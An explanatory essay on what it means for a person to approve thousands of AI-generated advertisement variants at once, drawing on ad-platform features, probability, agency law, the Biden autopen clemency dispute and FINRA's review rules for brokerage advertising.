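# Meaningful human approval of AI output produced in thousands of variants

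## How one approval comes to cover thousands of outputs

Human approval of AI output means that a person accepts something an AI system has made, so that it can go out in that person's name or an organisation's. For a single letter or advertisement, somebody reads it and approves or rejects it. But AI tools now turn one instruction into hundreds or thousands of advertisements, messages, trading orders or code changes, and the person in charge often gives a single approval for all of them.

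A variant is one of many outputs that an AI system makes from the same brief, template or objective. The approver is the person whose sign-off is supposed to cover those outputs. The scope of the approval is the set of outputs it actually covers, given what the approver knew and intended, which may be much smaller than the batch.

Suppose a brokerage firm uses an AI tool to produce 10,000 advertisements for an investment fund. One manager approves the campaign before anyone outside the firm sees it (pre-use approval, which brokerage rules often require). Nearly all the advertisements are fine, but ten promise a guaranteed return, which the fund does not offer. The manager did not write those words and may never have seen them. How the false promise got in depends on how the tool makes its variants.

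### Four ways of making variants

The simplest method is slot filling. A template is a fixed text or design with slots that the software fills differently in each variant. Meta's *Get Started with the Generative AI Features on Marketing API*, a guide for developers who place advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, includes a template with one slot for a product's name and another for its price. The software takes both from the advertiser's catalogue, so a catalogue of 10,000 products yields 10,000 advertisements. Google's search advertisements accept slots too, and Adobe's *Google Ads responsive search ad settings* describes an optional default text that appears when the data file has no valid value. If ten rows of the brokerage's data file contain the phrase "guaranteed return", perhaps copied from a savings product, ten advertisements will contain it, and nobody would find the mistake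 by reading the template.

Recombination starts from finished pieces and varies their arrangement. For a responsive search ad, according to Google's *About responsive search ads*, the advertiser writes up to 15 headlines and 4 descriptions, and Google's software puts them together in any order. A full-size advertisement shows three headlines and two descriptions. There are 15 choices for the first headline, 14 for the second and 13 for the third, then 4 for the first description and 3 for the second:

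15 × 14 × 13 × 4 × 3 = 32,760

That figure leaves out shorter advertisements, which Google can make from as few as one headline and one description. Including them gives (15 + 210 + 2,730) × (4 + 12) = 47,280 advertisements that could appear under the advertiser's name. Most of these will never run, because Google avoids redundant combinations and tests the most promising ones.

Headlines that are true separately can mislead when combined. Suppose two of the brokerage's true headlines are "Aims for 6% a Year" and "Guaranteed: No Entry Fee". When the second directly follows the first, a hurried reader sees a guaranteed 6%. This happens in 312 of the 32,760 full-size advertisements, a little under one in a hundred, because the pair can fill positions one and two or positions two and three, with any of 13 other headlines in the remaining position and any of 12 arrangements of descriptions. Google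 warns advertisers to check that their lines make sense in combination and lets them pin a line to a fixed position. Pinning one headline and one description to the first positions cuts the number of possible full-size advertisements to 14 × 13 × 3 = 546, but Google advises most advertisers against pinning because it leaves the software fewer options to test.

In free generation, a language model writes new wording. Meta's text generation feature suggests alternatives to the advertiser's main text, and may also draw on earlier advertisements and the business's Facebook page. The sample output in Meta's guide starts with the line "Buy some cool LED TV at cheap price". The alternatives include "an unbeatable price" and "high-quality options", but the word "cheap" supports neither claim. Changing "steady growth" to "guaranteed growth" would be no larger a step. Meta does not warrant that the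 generated text is accurate.

Google's equivalent is text customization, which writes extra headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's web page, existing advertisements and keywords. Google's *About text customization in Search campaigns* gives an example in which an advertiser supplies five lines about a phone and the software adds four more, including "Trade-in offers available". Google uses quality models to check such lines against the web page, so a mistake on the page can pass into the advertisements. Advertisers are also contributing less and less themselves. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that advertisers need to provide only context and guidance for the tools Meta announced in June 2026.

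Software then selects which variants people see, based on performance. Google's software shows the combination it predicts will do best, and uses its own generated lines only where it predicts they will outperform the advertiser's. Meta's *Advantage+ Creative* explains that the company's software shows each account holder the version that person is most likely to respond to. *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026) says that in Meta's automated campaigns, the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and a set of images and texts, and the system determines who sees which version, where, and at what price. When Meta launched its automated shopping campaigns in 2022, they could test up to 150 combinations.

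Selection matters for the brokerage because the ten advertisements in 10,000 that falsely promise a guaranteed return may get more than one viewing in a thousand. A guaranteed return is an attractive offer, and if those ten draw more clicks than the rest, the software could show them in 200,000 of a million viewings. Ori Gold, who runs the Australian agency Bench Media, told Gray (2026), in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, that a variation can earn a better click rate and still mislead the customer.

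### The time it takes to read them

Reading 10,000 advertisements at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours, slightly more than two 40-hour weeks with no breaks. All 32,760 full-size combinations from the search example would take 273 hours, or nearly seven weeks. Reading the 19 lines that make up those combinations takes less than ten minutes at the same pace, so a busy manager has an obvious reason to read only the lines and approve all the advertisements.

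The batch may also change during review. Google reviews its generated lines at least every 48 hours and refreshes them as needed. A manager who spent two working weeks reading advertisements could finish to find that some were no longer in use and that new ones were running that nobody at the firm had read. Gold and David Halter, of the agency Dentsu, both told Gray that the hours these tools save in production can end up being spent on checking.

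### What an advertiser can review or switch off

Google shows a preview while the advertiser writes a responsive search ad, but only of some combinations. The settings of AI Max, a bundle of AI features for search campaigns, matter more. Switching on AI Max also switches on text customization and final URL expansion, a feature that sends people to whichever page of the advertiser's site seems most relevant. Advertisers can turn off each one separately. Final URL expansion can override pinning, so a brokerage that had pinned "Capital at risk" to the first description could lose the warning if it switched on AI Max and left final URL expansion on.

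Google has since offered text disclaimers as a remedy. *AI Max Turns 1 with new ways to steer performance* announced them in April 2026, and they work alongside final URL expansion. Once Google has approved a disclaimer, it appears in every search advertisement in the campaign, apart from rare cases of truncation. However, if Google's policy review rejects the disclaimer, the advertisement may run without it, according to Google's *About text disclaimers for Search ads*. Even when the disclaimer appears, it does not remove the word "guaranteed" from the headline above it.

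Some campaigns moved to AI Max without the advertiser choosing it. *We're upgrading Dynamic Search Ads to AI Max* (Ervin, 2026) set out Google's plan to convert certain older campaigns automatically from September 2026. Campaigns that already used automatically created text would keep AI-written text on by default. Those that used only a campaign-wide setting for looser keyword matching would get the new search matching but no AI text. Nothing changed for accounts that had enabled neither feature, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads broad match campaigns face AI Max auto upgrade* (2026). The conversion therefore mostly carried forward an earlier choice, though whoever made it may have had a less capable tool in mind.

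Performance Max, a campaign type that runs across all of Google's advertising space, leaves more to the software. An advertiser can supply up to 15 headlines, 5 descriptions, 20 images and 5 videos per asset group, according to Google's *Best practices for asset groups in Performance Max campaigns*. With that many assets, there are 1,500 ways to combine one headline, one description and one image. The setting for AI-written text is on unless the advertiser unticks a box. Retailers who attach a product feed also get other automatic changes. To opt out of those, they must ask Google, which usually takes three to five business days, according to Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns*. If an advertiser uploads no video, Google makes one from the campaign's text and images.

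Much of the control in Performance Max comes after publication. Google's *Controlling text customization in Performance Max campaigns* describes how an advertiser can open a report, find the lines marked as the work of Google AI and remove them one by one. The advertiser can also remove videos that the software has shortened, reshaped or given a voice-over, and Google's *About advanced reporting and controls for creative video automation in Performance Max* describes a switch for turning those changes off in advance. Removing a bad line stops it from running again but does not help the people who have already read it.

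Advertisers can also give instructions beforehand. *We're expanding beta access to text guidelines for all advertisers globally* (Grover, 2026) describes rules written in ordinary language, such as "don't imply our products are cheap". AI Brief, a newer tool that Google began introducing in 2026, takes similar rules and shows sample lines before the advertiser commits. The brokerage could write "never promise a return" and review the samples.

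Meta's written rules look stricter. *Get Started with Advantage+ Creative*, Meta's guide to its programming interface, lists 20 automatic changes to an advertisement, from cropping an image to translating the text. The advertiser can accept or refuse each one, and only the change that fits images to the available space is on by default. If any chosen change generates content with AI, the advertisement must start paused, and the advertiser previews it before setting it live. But the guide lists preview support for only nine of the 20 changes, and translation of written text is not among them. For a translated voice-over, the preview plays the first six seconds.

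Advertising buyers describe a looser arrangement. Susan Harangi of the agency Edge Marketing told Gray that a number of Meta's enhancements are on by default, and that Meta has added some to advertisements that were running before the features existed. The guide covers software that connects directly to Meta's systems, and defaults can differ in the dashboard that most advertisers use, so both accounts may be right. Gold's agency has found text variations that changed the meaning of an offer and crops that hid a disclaimer, often enough that it now checks for them routinely. These reports come from a few executives and give no error rate, but they do establish that the brokerage's problem is ordinary.

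Platforms also run their own checks. As of 2024, Google was reviewing every variant of a data-driven advertisement in Display & Video 360, its tool for buying display and video advertising, and one rejected variant stopped the whole set. That review tests compliance with Google's policies and does not replace the advertiser's sign-off. *AI and Deepfakes*, guidance from the ASA, the British advertising regulator, states that advertisers remain responsible even for what automated tools produce.

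### What the manager may have signed

The form on the brokerage manager's desk probably says "campaign approved" and has a line for a signature. Those words fit at least five different things that the manager could have been approving:

- Each item. The manager read all 10,000 advertisements and accepted them one at a time. Meta's routine of pausing, previewing and activating an advertisement has this form, and it is manageable when there are five versions of a sentence.
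- A template. The manager read the fixed wording and the list of what could go into the slots, or the 19 headlines and descriptions, and left the assembly to the software.
- A sample, meaning the outputs that a person inspects in order to judge the whole batch. The manager read perhaps 200 advertisements, found nothing wrong and passed the remaining 9,800 on the strength of them. The sample lines in AI Brief invite a small version of this.
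- An objective, the quantity that the system works to increase, such as clicks or sales. The manager agreed that the campaign should bring in as many new investors as possible for a given budget, and the software chose the words that did so.
- Operating limits, which are enforced bounds on what the system may do, together with the means to stop it. The manager set a spending cap, a list of banned phrases and a rule for pausing the campaign, and accepted in advance whatever stayed inside them.

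In practice, a sign-off can combine these methods. The manager might have read the template, glanced at 50 finished advertisements and relied on a list of banned phrases that included "guaranteed profit" but not "guaranteed return". The form and the ten advertisements would look the same, and it would still be an open question whether the manager had approved those ten.

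## What it means to approve something

Whether the manager approved those ten advertisements depends on what the signature meant. By signing, a manager can do three things. The manager can authorise the advertisements, which means permitting them beforehand to go out in the firm's name. The manager can also attest to having examined them, and can accept responsibility by promising to answer for them if they turn out to be wrong. Someone who reads a single letter and signs it does all three at once and has no reason to distinguish them. With 10,000 variants, a manager can do one without the others, and people easily mistake evidence of one for proof of another.

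### Each act without the others

Approving something can mean permitting it, attesting to its contents or accepting liability for it, and a person can do one of these without the others. A homeowner going abroad may give her brother a power of attorney to sell her house. She authorises a contract that does not exist yet, so she cannot be attesting to its contents. An auditor who signs a company's accounts states that he or she has examined the books, but gives nobody permission to spend anything. A father who guarantees his daughter's rent agrees to pay if she does not, though he may never have seen the flat or told her to take it.

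An attestation is only as reliable as the examination behind it, as the American foreclosure scandal of 2010 showed. In many US states a lender must sue to repossess a home, and lenders usually supported these cases with affidavits, sworn statements in which an employee claimed personal knowledge of the borrower's file. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which is about one a minute over a 176-hour working month. He did not read the affidavits in full, check the records attached to them or sign in front of a notary. Newspapers called the practice robo-signing. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and in 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers (the companies that collect loan payments) agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion over robo-signing and other abuses.

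Lenders called the false attestations a technicality, since most of the borrowers had stopped paying. The lenders had also authorised the lawsuits, but neither fact made the attestations true. The courts wanted somebody to open each file to find any borrower who had paid or any loan the bank did not own.

The wording the manager signs therefore matters a good deal. If the manager read only 200 of the 10,000 advertisements, "I have reviewed the attached advertisements" is false, even if all 10,000 are perfect. "I authorise this campaign" can be true even if the manager read none of them. An attestation can also cover something other than the outputs. For example, US rules require a brokerage's chief executive to certify its trading controls, and this certification covers the controls rather than any particular order.

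### Responsible for an advertisement nobody approved

Advertising regulators regularly hold companies responsible for advertisements that nobody at the company approved. RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen* describes the clearest British case. A seller called Golden Vape listed a product on eBay, and a separate shopping site, Shoparade.uk, automatically turned the listing into a search advertisement with prices, pictures and a link to buy. Golden Vape said it had never run or approved any advertising on Google or any other platform. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) still found it responsible, reasoning that advertisers must ensure nobody promotes their products in a way that breaks the rules, whether or not they place the ads themselves.

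Other companies had at least chosen the automated tool. The clothing brand Stripe & Stare used Google's Performance Max, which picked a picture from the inner pages of the brand's website, according to Mondaq's *After the ASA upholds complaints against Nike, Lacoste and Superdry*. The picture showed a model with an unbuttoned top, and the advertisement appeared on a gaming website. The ASA ruled that the advertisement presented the model as a stereotypical sexual object and that the brand was primarily responsible. Google's software also supplied the headline "Weight Loss Injections" for an advertisement for Phlo Technologies, an online pharmacy. According to Mondaq, the headline broke the ban on promoting prescription medicines to the public.

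In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, does not have to show that an advertiser meant to deceive. When it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply in September 2024, its chair at the time, Lina Khan, said that AI has no exemption from existing law, according to Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply*. Those cases involved companies that made deceptive claims about AI or sold tools that could help others deceive, so they do not directly show how the law treats an honest firm whose software wrote a false claim. But the largest judgments among them involved promises about earnings, which are close to promises of a guaranteed return.

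Regulators have a good reason to ignore whether anyone approved an advertisement. If a company could escape liability by showing that nobody had read the advertisement, its safest policy would be to read as little as possible. A misled customer is equally badly off whether or not anyone read it, and the company chose the tool, supplies its material and collects the revenue.

The brokerage is therefore responsible for the ten advertisements whichever of the five things its manager approved. But a firm's responsibility for an advertisement does not prove that the firm approved it. Golden Vape was responsible for an advertisement it said it had never seen, and the ruling does not mean that it had accepted that advertisement. The scope of the approval still matters for other questions, such as whether the sign-off gave the firm any assurance and whether the manager personally did something wrong.

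### From the generator to the output

The case for saying that the manager did approve the ten advertisements is short:

1. The manager approved the generator, meaning the tool together with its brief.
2. The generator made this advertisement.
3. So the manager approved this advertisement.

The conclusion follows only if whoever approves a generator also approves everything it makes. That premise seems doubtful, because a diner can approve of a restaurant without approving of the undercooked chicken it serves.

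People approve things under a description. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe made the corresponding point about action in *Intention* (1957). A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank. The same act is then intentional under the description "sawing a plank" but not under "sawing Smith's plank". Similarly, the manager may have approved "advertisements that present our fund as the brief describes it". An advertisement that promises a guaranteed return does not fit that description, even though the approved tool produced it and it sits in the approved folder.

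This answer can look too convenient, because a manager could respond to every complaint by saying, "I only approved the good ones." An approval with that scope could never cover a bad output, so it would give no assurance about any output. To avoid this, the description of what was approved has to come from evidence about the moment of signing: what the manager had read, what was on the form, and what he or she knew about how the tool goes wrong. It also helps to ask what the manager would have done if a colleague had shown him or her one of the ten advertisements before launch. If the manager would have pulled it, it was probably outside what he or she intended. A manager who would have let it run because it would sell can hardly appeal to the brief.

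A manager who knows the error rate is a harder case. Suppose the vendor has warned that about one advertisement in a thousand will contain a false claim, and the manager signs anyway. The manager has authorised a risk, and may deserve more blame than a colleague who had no warning. But authorising a risk is different from approving the harm, and the manager would still remove a false claim on seeing it. Similarly, a surgeon can perform an operation knowing that one patient in a hundred dies during it, without approving of any death.

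Approving a tool amounts to approving its outputs when the description of the tool leaves nothing open. This is the case when a template has one slot, only four words can fill it, and the manager has read all four resulting sentences. The wider the gap between what the manager understood and what the tool can produce, the weaker the case that approving the tool meant approving its outputs.

### Does all delegation work this way?

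A defender of the argument can reply that organisations rely on approvals of this kind. A company director does not read every letter the sales department sends, and nobody calls those letters unapproved. If approving a copywriter's job also approves what the copywriter writes, then approving a text generator should also approve its output.

The law of agency, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), supports part of this reply. The American Law Institute summarised the US rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. The principal need not have foreseen the particular act. Someone sent to an auction to furnish an office can buy twelve oak chairs that the employer has never heard of, and the employer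 must pay for them. In this sense, most of the brokerage's 10,000 advertisements were authorised even if nobody read them.

However, the same rule does not cover the ten. A copywriter told to advertise an investment fund could not reasonably believe that the firm wanted a false guarantee. The firm might still have to compensate a customer who relied on the copywriter's words, but that is again a matter of responsibility, which agency lawyers distinguish from actual authority.

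This rule also relies on the copywriter's beliefs about what the firm wants, which set the limits of the job if they are reasonable. A copywriter who is unsure can ask. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent, so the rules on authority apply to an AI tool only by analogy. Because there is no agent whose understanding could fill gaps in the brief, the limits have to come from what the manager understood and any restrictions the firm built into the tool. A capable language model may well infer that a brokerage does not want to lie, but the manager's signature does not establish that the model will make that inference every time.

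Delegation also cannot give a principal the personal knowledge that attestation requires, because authorizing someone else to act is not a way of reading the file. Even if Stephan's colleagues had prepared every affidavit perfectly, he would not have had the knowledge he swore to.

In agency law, a principal can approve an agent's unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification. The act then counts as if the agent had had authority from the start. Under the *Restatement*, a ratification generally does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts and was unaware of not knowing them. However, a court may hold a principal to a ratification if the principal knew enough to be suspicious and chose not to look.

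Suppose that after the campaign has run for a week, the manager sees a dashboard of clicks and new accounts, is pleased with the figures, and extends the campaign. This barely ratifies the false promise, because the dashboard did not show the wording. If the manager receives a customer's complaint the next morning quoting the words "guaranteed return" and leaves the advertisements up, that is a much stronger ratification.

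### Approving categories: the Biden clemency grants

President Joe Biden's last clemency grants raise the same problem without any AI. On 17 January 2025, three days before leaving office, Biden commuted 2,490 sentences, the most by any president in a single day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). He said the recipients had been convicted of non-violent drug offences and were serving disproportionately long sentences. Staff signed many of the late grants with an autopen, a machine that reproduces the president's signature.

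Charlie Savage and Tyler Pager reported in the *New York Times* in July 2025 that Biden had not approved each name in the large categories. He had discussed possible criteria with his aides and chosen the standards for who would qualify. Afterward, the Bureau of Prisons kept sending information about particular inmates, which led to small changes in the list. The staff ran the final version through the autopen without going back to him. Biden told the newspaper, "I made every decision," and said he had used the machine because "we're talking about a whole lot of people." Axios found records indicating that he would have had to sign only a few documents for each large group. That weakens his explanation for using the autopen but does not show that he left the decision to others.

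The use of an autopen matters less than the public argument suggested. The Justice Department concluded in *Whether the President May Sign a Bill by Directing That His Signature* (2005) that a president who has decided to sign a bill may tell a subordinate to attach the signature, for example by autopen. The opinion does not let the president delegate the decision to sign, as The Wall Street Journal points out in *GOP-Led House Panel Urges DOJ to Probe Biden's Executive Actions*. The Constitution does not mention a signature for pardons, and presidents have not personally signed a grant for every person in the mass amnesties that followed wars, according to experts Jacobson (2025) interviewed for *No, Donald Trump can't unilaterally revoke Biden 'autopen' pardons*.

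The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee questions whether Biden himself made the decisions that were signed by autopen. The committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025) accuses senior aides of exercising presidential authority without his direct authorisation. The majority found serious gaps in the records of what he had approved, and the committee's chairman, James Comer, called the executive actions that staff performed and signed by autopen "null and void". *Republicans unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies* (Brown and Cappelletti, 2025) notes that the full report treats every autopen action as void unless there is evidence that Biden took it, but offers no concrete instance of a policy that aides enacted without his knowledge.

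The committee's Democrats replied that no witness could name one either. Their memorandum (House Oversight Committee Democrats, 2025) cites 14 former officials and aides who gave nearly 60 hours of testimony. Jeff Zients, Biden's last chief of staff, described "many, many meetings" about pardons. The Democrats also respond to Comer's objection that "the president himself has to know who he's pardoning." They point out that President Donald Trump pardoned more than 1,500 people over the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, then explained that going through the cases one by one would be "very, very cumbersome". The charge of inconsistency is fair, but Comer's principle could still be right, and both presidents could have fallen short of it.

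The two grants differ in a way that bears on the argument from generator to output. Trump's proclamation mostly pardoned a class of people, those convicted of offences related to the events at the Capitol. When a president pardons a class, everyone who fits the description is pardoned and no one else is. Biden's staff turned his criteria into lists of named people, and such a list can include someone who doesn't meet the criteria.

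Bradley Weinsheimer, a senior Justice Department lawyer, believed this had happened. In an email to the White House the day after the grants, Weinsheimer (2025) called it untrue, or at least misleading, to describe all the recipients as non-violent drug offenders. The department had been able to check only a small part of an early list, and had marked 19 people on it as highly problematic. Sixteen of them received clemency, including one who had pleaded guilty to state charges related to murder after shooting a woman and her two-year-old child. Weinsheimer had "no idea" whether Biden knew of these backgrounds.

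Whether Biden's approval covered a particular grant depends on what his criteria were. If they looked only at the federal drug offence and the length of the sentence, someone with a violent state conviction might meet them, and his approval would cover that grant even if the details dismayed him. If the criteria excluded people with violent histories and the staff applied them badly, his approval would not cover it. It is unclear from the published emails which of these is true.

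The scope of the warrants was also unclear. They commuted sentences "for the offenses described to the Department of Justice", but officials there did not know which description this meant. Weinsheimer set out four possibilities. The words might cover every federal offence for which the inmate was serving time, or only those in certain spreadsheets from the Sentencing Commission. They might have no effect at all, because nobody had described any offences. Or, as Weinsheimer wanted, the president might still give a direction, ideally a list of the offences covered for each inmate. *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) reports emails that show officials struggling to interpret and correct the grants.

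Biden's staff had noticed the difference between approving criteria and approving documents. Axios reported that Stef Feldman, who managed the paperwork and the autopen, asked on 16 January for an email confirming that Biden "signs off on the specific documents when they are ready". In another email, quoted by Senator Cruz's office, an official wrote that the president "doesn't review the warrants" and asked how to handle questions about whether he had approved them. Feldman's request was sensible because confirmation of the final documents would have covered the late changes to the list, although it would not have shown that Biden knew anything about the people on it.

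The two sides also disagree about who has the burden of proof. The committee would treat the grants as void until somebody documents Biden's approval. A Justice Department letter that KVIA published goes further, arguing that Biden's statement amounts to an admission that the commutations Weinsheimer objected to were never valid. Trump declared all of Biden's autopen documents void in December 2025. But Brian Kalt, a law professor, told Jacobson that in court the government would have to prove that Biden had not authorised a pardon. That would be difficult, since Biden says he did. A source cited in CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* said prosecutors had dropped the criminal investigation because they could not find a legal basis for it. Officials quoted in the Washington Examiner's *DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports* (2026)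 said it was still active in March 2026.

If Biden's account is accurate, it gives good reason to think he authorised clemency for certain categories of people, but it is not an attestation about each of the 2,490 individuals. "I made every decision" could refer to decisions about categories or about individuals, and much of the dispute comes from people reading it differently.

### Confidence in each and confidence in all

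Suppose now that the brokerage's tool is very good, and that each advertisement is 99.9% likely to be sound. That is a rate the manager might have estimated from a sample. Pick any one of the 10,000, and the manager can be confident in it. The expected number of bad advertisements is nevertheless

10,000 × 0.001 = 10

and if the errors are independent of each other, the probability that there are none is

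0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045

or about 0.005%, roughly one chance in 22,000. With this tool a bad advertisement becomes more likely than not once the batch reaches 693. For the manager to be 95% sure that a batch of 10,000 contains no bad ones, the tool could make only about one error in 195,000 advertisements.

Independence makes a large difference to this result. Variants often share wording, and one mistake in a shared template spoils all the advertisements made from it. Suppose that each template is 99.9% likely to be sound and that an advertisement is bad only when its template is:

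| How the 10,000 advertisements are made | Expected number bad | Chance that none is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Each one separately | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1,000 templates, 10 advertisements each | 10 | 37% |
| 100 templates, 100 advertisements each | 10 | 90% |
| One template for all | 10 | 99.9% |

The expected number of bad advertisements is the same however the errors are correlated. If all 10,000 advertisements come from a single template, the batch will almost certainly be clean, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that every advertisement is bad. The manager therefore learns little about the batch from the reliability of each item without also knowing how the errors are correlated.

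Two philosophical paradoxes concern the gap between believing each statement in a set and believing all of them together. Henry Kyburg described the lottery paradox in 1961. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.99% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. But anyone who combines those 10,000 beliefs must believe that every ticket will lose, even though one is certain to win. In David Makinson's preface paradox (1965), a careful author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain some mistakes. The admission is sensible, but it contradicts the book's statements taken together.

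One common response, which Kyburg favoured, is to give up the rule that someone who reasonably believes each of many things may reasonably believe that all of them are true. On this view, the manager can reasonably accept each advertisement and still refuse to sign a statement that "every advertisement in this batch is accurate", because the small doubts about each one add up and the statement is almost certainly false.

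The two paradoxes also differ in the kind of evidence each person has, which matters for approval. Makinson's author has a specific reason for each statement, such as a document or a calculation. The holder of a lottery ticket has only the odds, which are the same for every ticket, including the winner. A manager who has read all 10,000 advertisements is like the author, having probably missed some errors but examined each advertisement individually. A manager who relies on the 99.9% figure is like the ticket holder. That manager can say a great deal about the tool, but everything they can say about any one advertisement applies equally to the ten bad ones.

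### Control, and who takes the blame

If nobody can read everything, perhaps the manager should aim for control instead. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars in mind. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

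Neither condition requires anyone to inspect each output, so a person could have meaningful control over a million advertisements. But both are still demanding. A tool that selects advertisements for clicks fails the tracking condition because it responds to what people click on, not to the manager's strong reason to keep false promises out. A list of banned phrases comes closer, but it responds to wording, not to whether a claim is false. The tracing condition fails if the manager believes the tool only rearranges approved sentences when it writes new ones, unless somebody else in the chain understands the tool and accepts responsibility for it.

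Tracking does not specify whose reasons should count. The sales department wants new accounts, the compliance department wants accurate claims, and investors want to know what they are buying. A system can respond closely to one group's reasons without responding to another's, so a firm that says its advertising tool is under human control should be able to say which people it means.

A firm can also put a person beside a system mainly to have somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light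 led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, yet they received much of the blame.

The brokerage's manager could easily end up in the same position. Someone who has a day to approve 10,000 advertisements and can preview only some of them cannot prevent many errors. If the firm dismisses the manager after the first complaint and keeps the tool and the deadline, it has learned nothing about why the false promise went out. The ASA's rule helps a little because it places responsibility on the advertiser, which can change the tool, the deadline or the number of reviewers. The rule leaves open which employee was at fault. Elish's point does not excuse a manager who signed "I have read these advertisements" without reading them, because that statement was false whatever the deadline was.

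## Approving each item: what rules require of the reviewer

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates American brokerages under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Rule 2210 requires a qualified supervisor to approve each retail advertisement before anyone outside the firm sees it, with a few exceptions. In July 2026 FINRA proposed ending this requirement, partly because AI can produce advertisements faster than supervisors can read them.

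### What Rule 2210 demands

FINRA Rule 2210 sorts written communications by audience. A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, correspondence goes to 25 or fewer, and an institutional communication goes only to institutional investors. Firms may design their own review procedures for correspondence and institutional communications. For a retail communication, a registered principal (a supervisor who has passed a qualifying examination) must approve it before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. The firm must keep a copy along with the principal's name and the date of approval, so an investigator can find out who approved a particular advertisement, which isn't possible from a form marked "campaign approved".

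The same content standards apply to all three categories. Communications must be fair and balanced, and firms may not make false, exaggerated, promissory or misleading claims. For example, advertising a guaranteed return on a fund that offers none breaks several of these standards.

Regulatory Notice 26-14, which sets out FINRA's proposal, describes the main exceptions (FINRA, 2026). No principal has to approve posts in an interactive online forum beforehand, or communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. A firm may also reuse a communication that another firm has filed and FINRA's staff have found acceptable, provided it makes no material change, meaning one large enough that the earlier approval no longer covers the result. None of these exceptions covers the brokerage's 10,000 new advertisements from the earlier example, which all promote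 a fund.

The 25-customer line works well when the firm decides who receives what. When a platform's software decides, the firm may not know in advance whether an advertisement will cross it. Suppose one variant reaches 20 retail customers in its first week. Taken alone, it is correspondence and needs no prior approval. If it draws clicks and the software shows it to 20 more people the next week, it becomes a retail communication that lacks the required prior approval. The firm could treat the whole campaign as one communication, but then a single approval might seem to cover every variant, whatever it contained. The safe course is for a principal to approve every variant before launch.

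### How approved advertisements fared

Firms must file some kinds of retail communication with FINRA, whose staff review each one and write back to say whether it complies. A principal has to approve a communication before the firm files it. The results therefore show how often a second reader found fault with something that a first reader had passed. FINRA published these figures for 2023 to 2025:

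| Filings | Number | Share noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| All filings before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| First-year filings by new firms (included above) | 1,295 | 69% |
| Fund rankings and comparisons (included above) | 1,315 | 13% |
| All filings after first use | 172,898 | 10% |

The noncompliance rate in the table is higher for advertisements filed before first use (24%) than for those filed after (10%), mostly because new firms have to file early. New firms made 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant filings before first use. Without their filings, the rate before first use falls to about 6%, below the rate for filings after use.

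The figures are a poor guide to advertising in general, so we can't infer from them that 1,000 of the brokerage's 10,000 advertisements break the rules. Firms have to file only certain material, most of it about investment funds, and FINRA left voluntary filings out of the count. A few firms also account for a large share of the filings. The average firm in the data made 299, but the median firm made eight. "Noncompliant" covers everything from a false claim to a technical slip, and FINRA does not say how many filings were of each kind.

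The figures also do not measure how much good a principal's approval does. A principal who rejected 50 bad drafts and let one through appears in the data only as a failure. Measuring the benefit would require comparing approved communications with similar ones that no principal had read, and the rule leaves few of those to study. The figures do show that a principal's approval is weak proof of compliance. FINRA's staff found fault with about one in ten approved filings, even though the firms knew the staff would read them.

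FINRA uses the same data to argue that firms should be able to file fund rankings and comparisons after first use, because 13% of these were noncompliant, against 24% of all filings made before first use. That comparison makes the rankings look better than they should, because new firms push up the 24%. Of the fund communications that firms already file after use, 9.6% (14,479 of 150,295) were noncompliant, so the rankings were noncompliant somewhat more often than the group they would join.

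Review after publication is also slow for automated advertising. A firm has ten business days to file, and in 2025 FINRA's staff took another 15 on average, down from 38 in 2023. A faulty advertisement could therefore run for five weeks before the firm receives FINRA's letter. By then Google's software might have replaced the wording, and the letter would not cover the new version.

### The proposal to end universal approval

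Under Notice 26-14, each firm would write procedures that determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. The procedures would have to be reasonably designed to ensure that communications meet the content standards. A firm that chose not to review everything beforehand would have to train its staff, document the training and monitor whether people followed the procedures. It would also have to keep evidence of all this for FINRA. Firms already supervise institutional communications in much the same way, but for retail communications FINRA adds eight factors to consider:

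1. The nature and complexity of the product or service, and how familiar the firm or its staff are with it.
2. The qualifications and experience of whoever prepared the communication, including paid contributors and people who endorse it.
3. Whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services.
4. Whether it promotes something offered through an affiliate or another third party.
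5. Whether it appears to be tailored to a particular audience or person.
6. Whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons.
7. The medium and the method of distribution.
8. Any history of problems that the firm or a regulator has found with particular products, services or methods.

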